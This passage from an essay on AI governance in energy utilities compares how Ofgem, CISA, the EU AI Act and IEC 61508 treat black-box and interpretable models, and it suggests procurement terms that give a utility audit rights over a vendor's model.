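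Ofgem accepts black-box models if the company deals with the extra uncertainty. The company can test the model for accuracy and bias, check outputs against good data or expert knowledge, and decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. Companies should keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions and are detailed enough for someone to review the inputs where necessary. Ofgem doesn't necessarily expect them to disclose proprietary code. But it holds that a company can't outsource responsibility, so a utility that buys a proprietary model is still responsible for failures the model misses.

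Ofgem qualifies all of this with the word "proportionate" throughout its guidance. A company could reasonably decide that a model that ranks street-lighting cables needs a one-page description and a yearly test, while a model that selects which gas mains to leave in the ground needs an outside audit. Ofgem leaves that judgement to each company, so two companies could judge the same model differently.

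Demand for such judgements will probably grow. Lucy Yu's independent review for the British government, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, recommends moving the electricity system to AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning, with clear governance as systems become more autonomous.

Of these texts, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closest to favoring interpretable models. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. This voluntary guidance covers AI connected to the equipment that runs physical processes. It advises operators to look into interpretable models "or tools that make AI decisions more understandable" where they can, so a black box with SHAP plots would also satisfy it. But the agencies call it an open question whether explanation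 techniques are adequate for such equipment.

CISA and its partners want operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, know how its false alarms compare with its correct ones, and set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI. They also want operators to consider whether an established method would meet their needs before adopting a more complex one.

The agencies illustrate the choice with an invented plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan defines success as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and its requirements do not include a readable model. The only risk the agencies list for a faulty prediction is that the operator might replace equipment too early. For a planner, the greater danger is usually a failure that the model did not predict.

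| Text | Force | Interpretable model | Explanation | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 | Not required | Users must be able to interpret the output | Required |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Not required, though its methods suit written logic | Engineers must trace software to requirements | Required, and stricter at each level |
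| Ofgem | Good practice | Not required | In proportion to the risk | Testing and monitoring |
| CISA | Voluntary | One option to explore "where possible" | The other option | Testing, logging and regular validation |

A utility that wants a model its engineers and auditors can read will therefore have to ask for one in its contracts. McCann FitzGerald notes that organisations can already use procurement documents to require suppliers to meet the high-risk standard. The same documents could require the vendor to disclose the full calculation. If the vendor refuses, the utility can ask for the right to rerun the model on altered records and to keep a working copy of each year's version. These rights would allow most of the tests described above.
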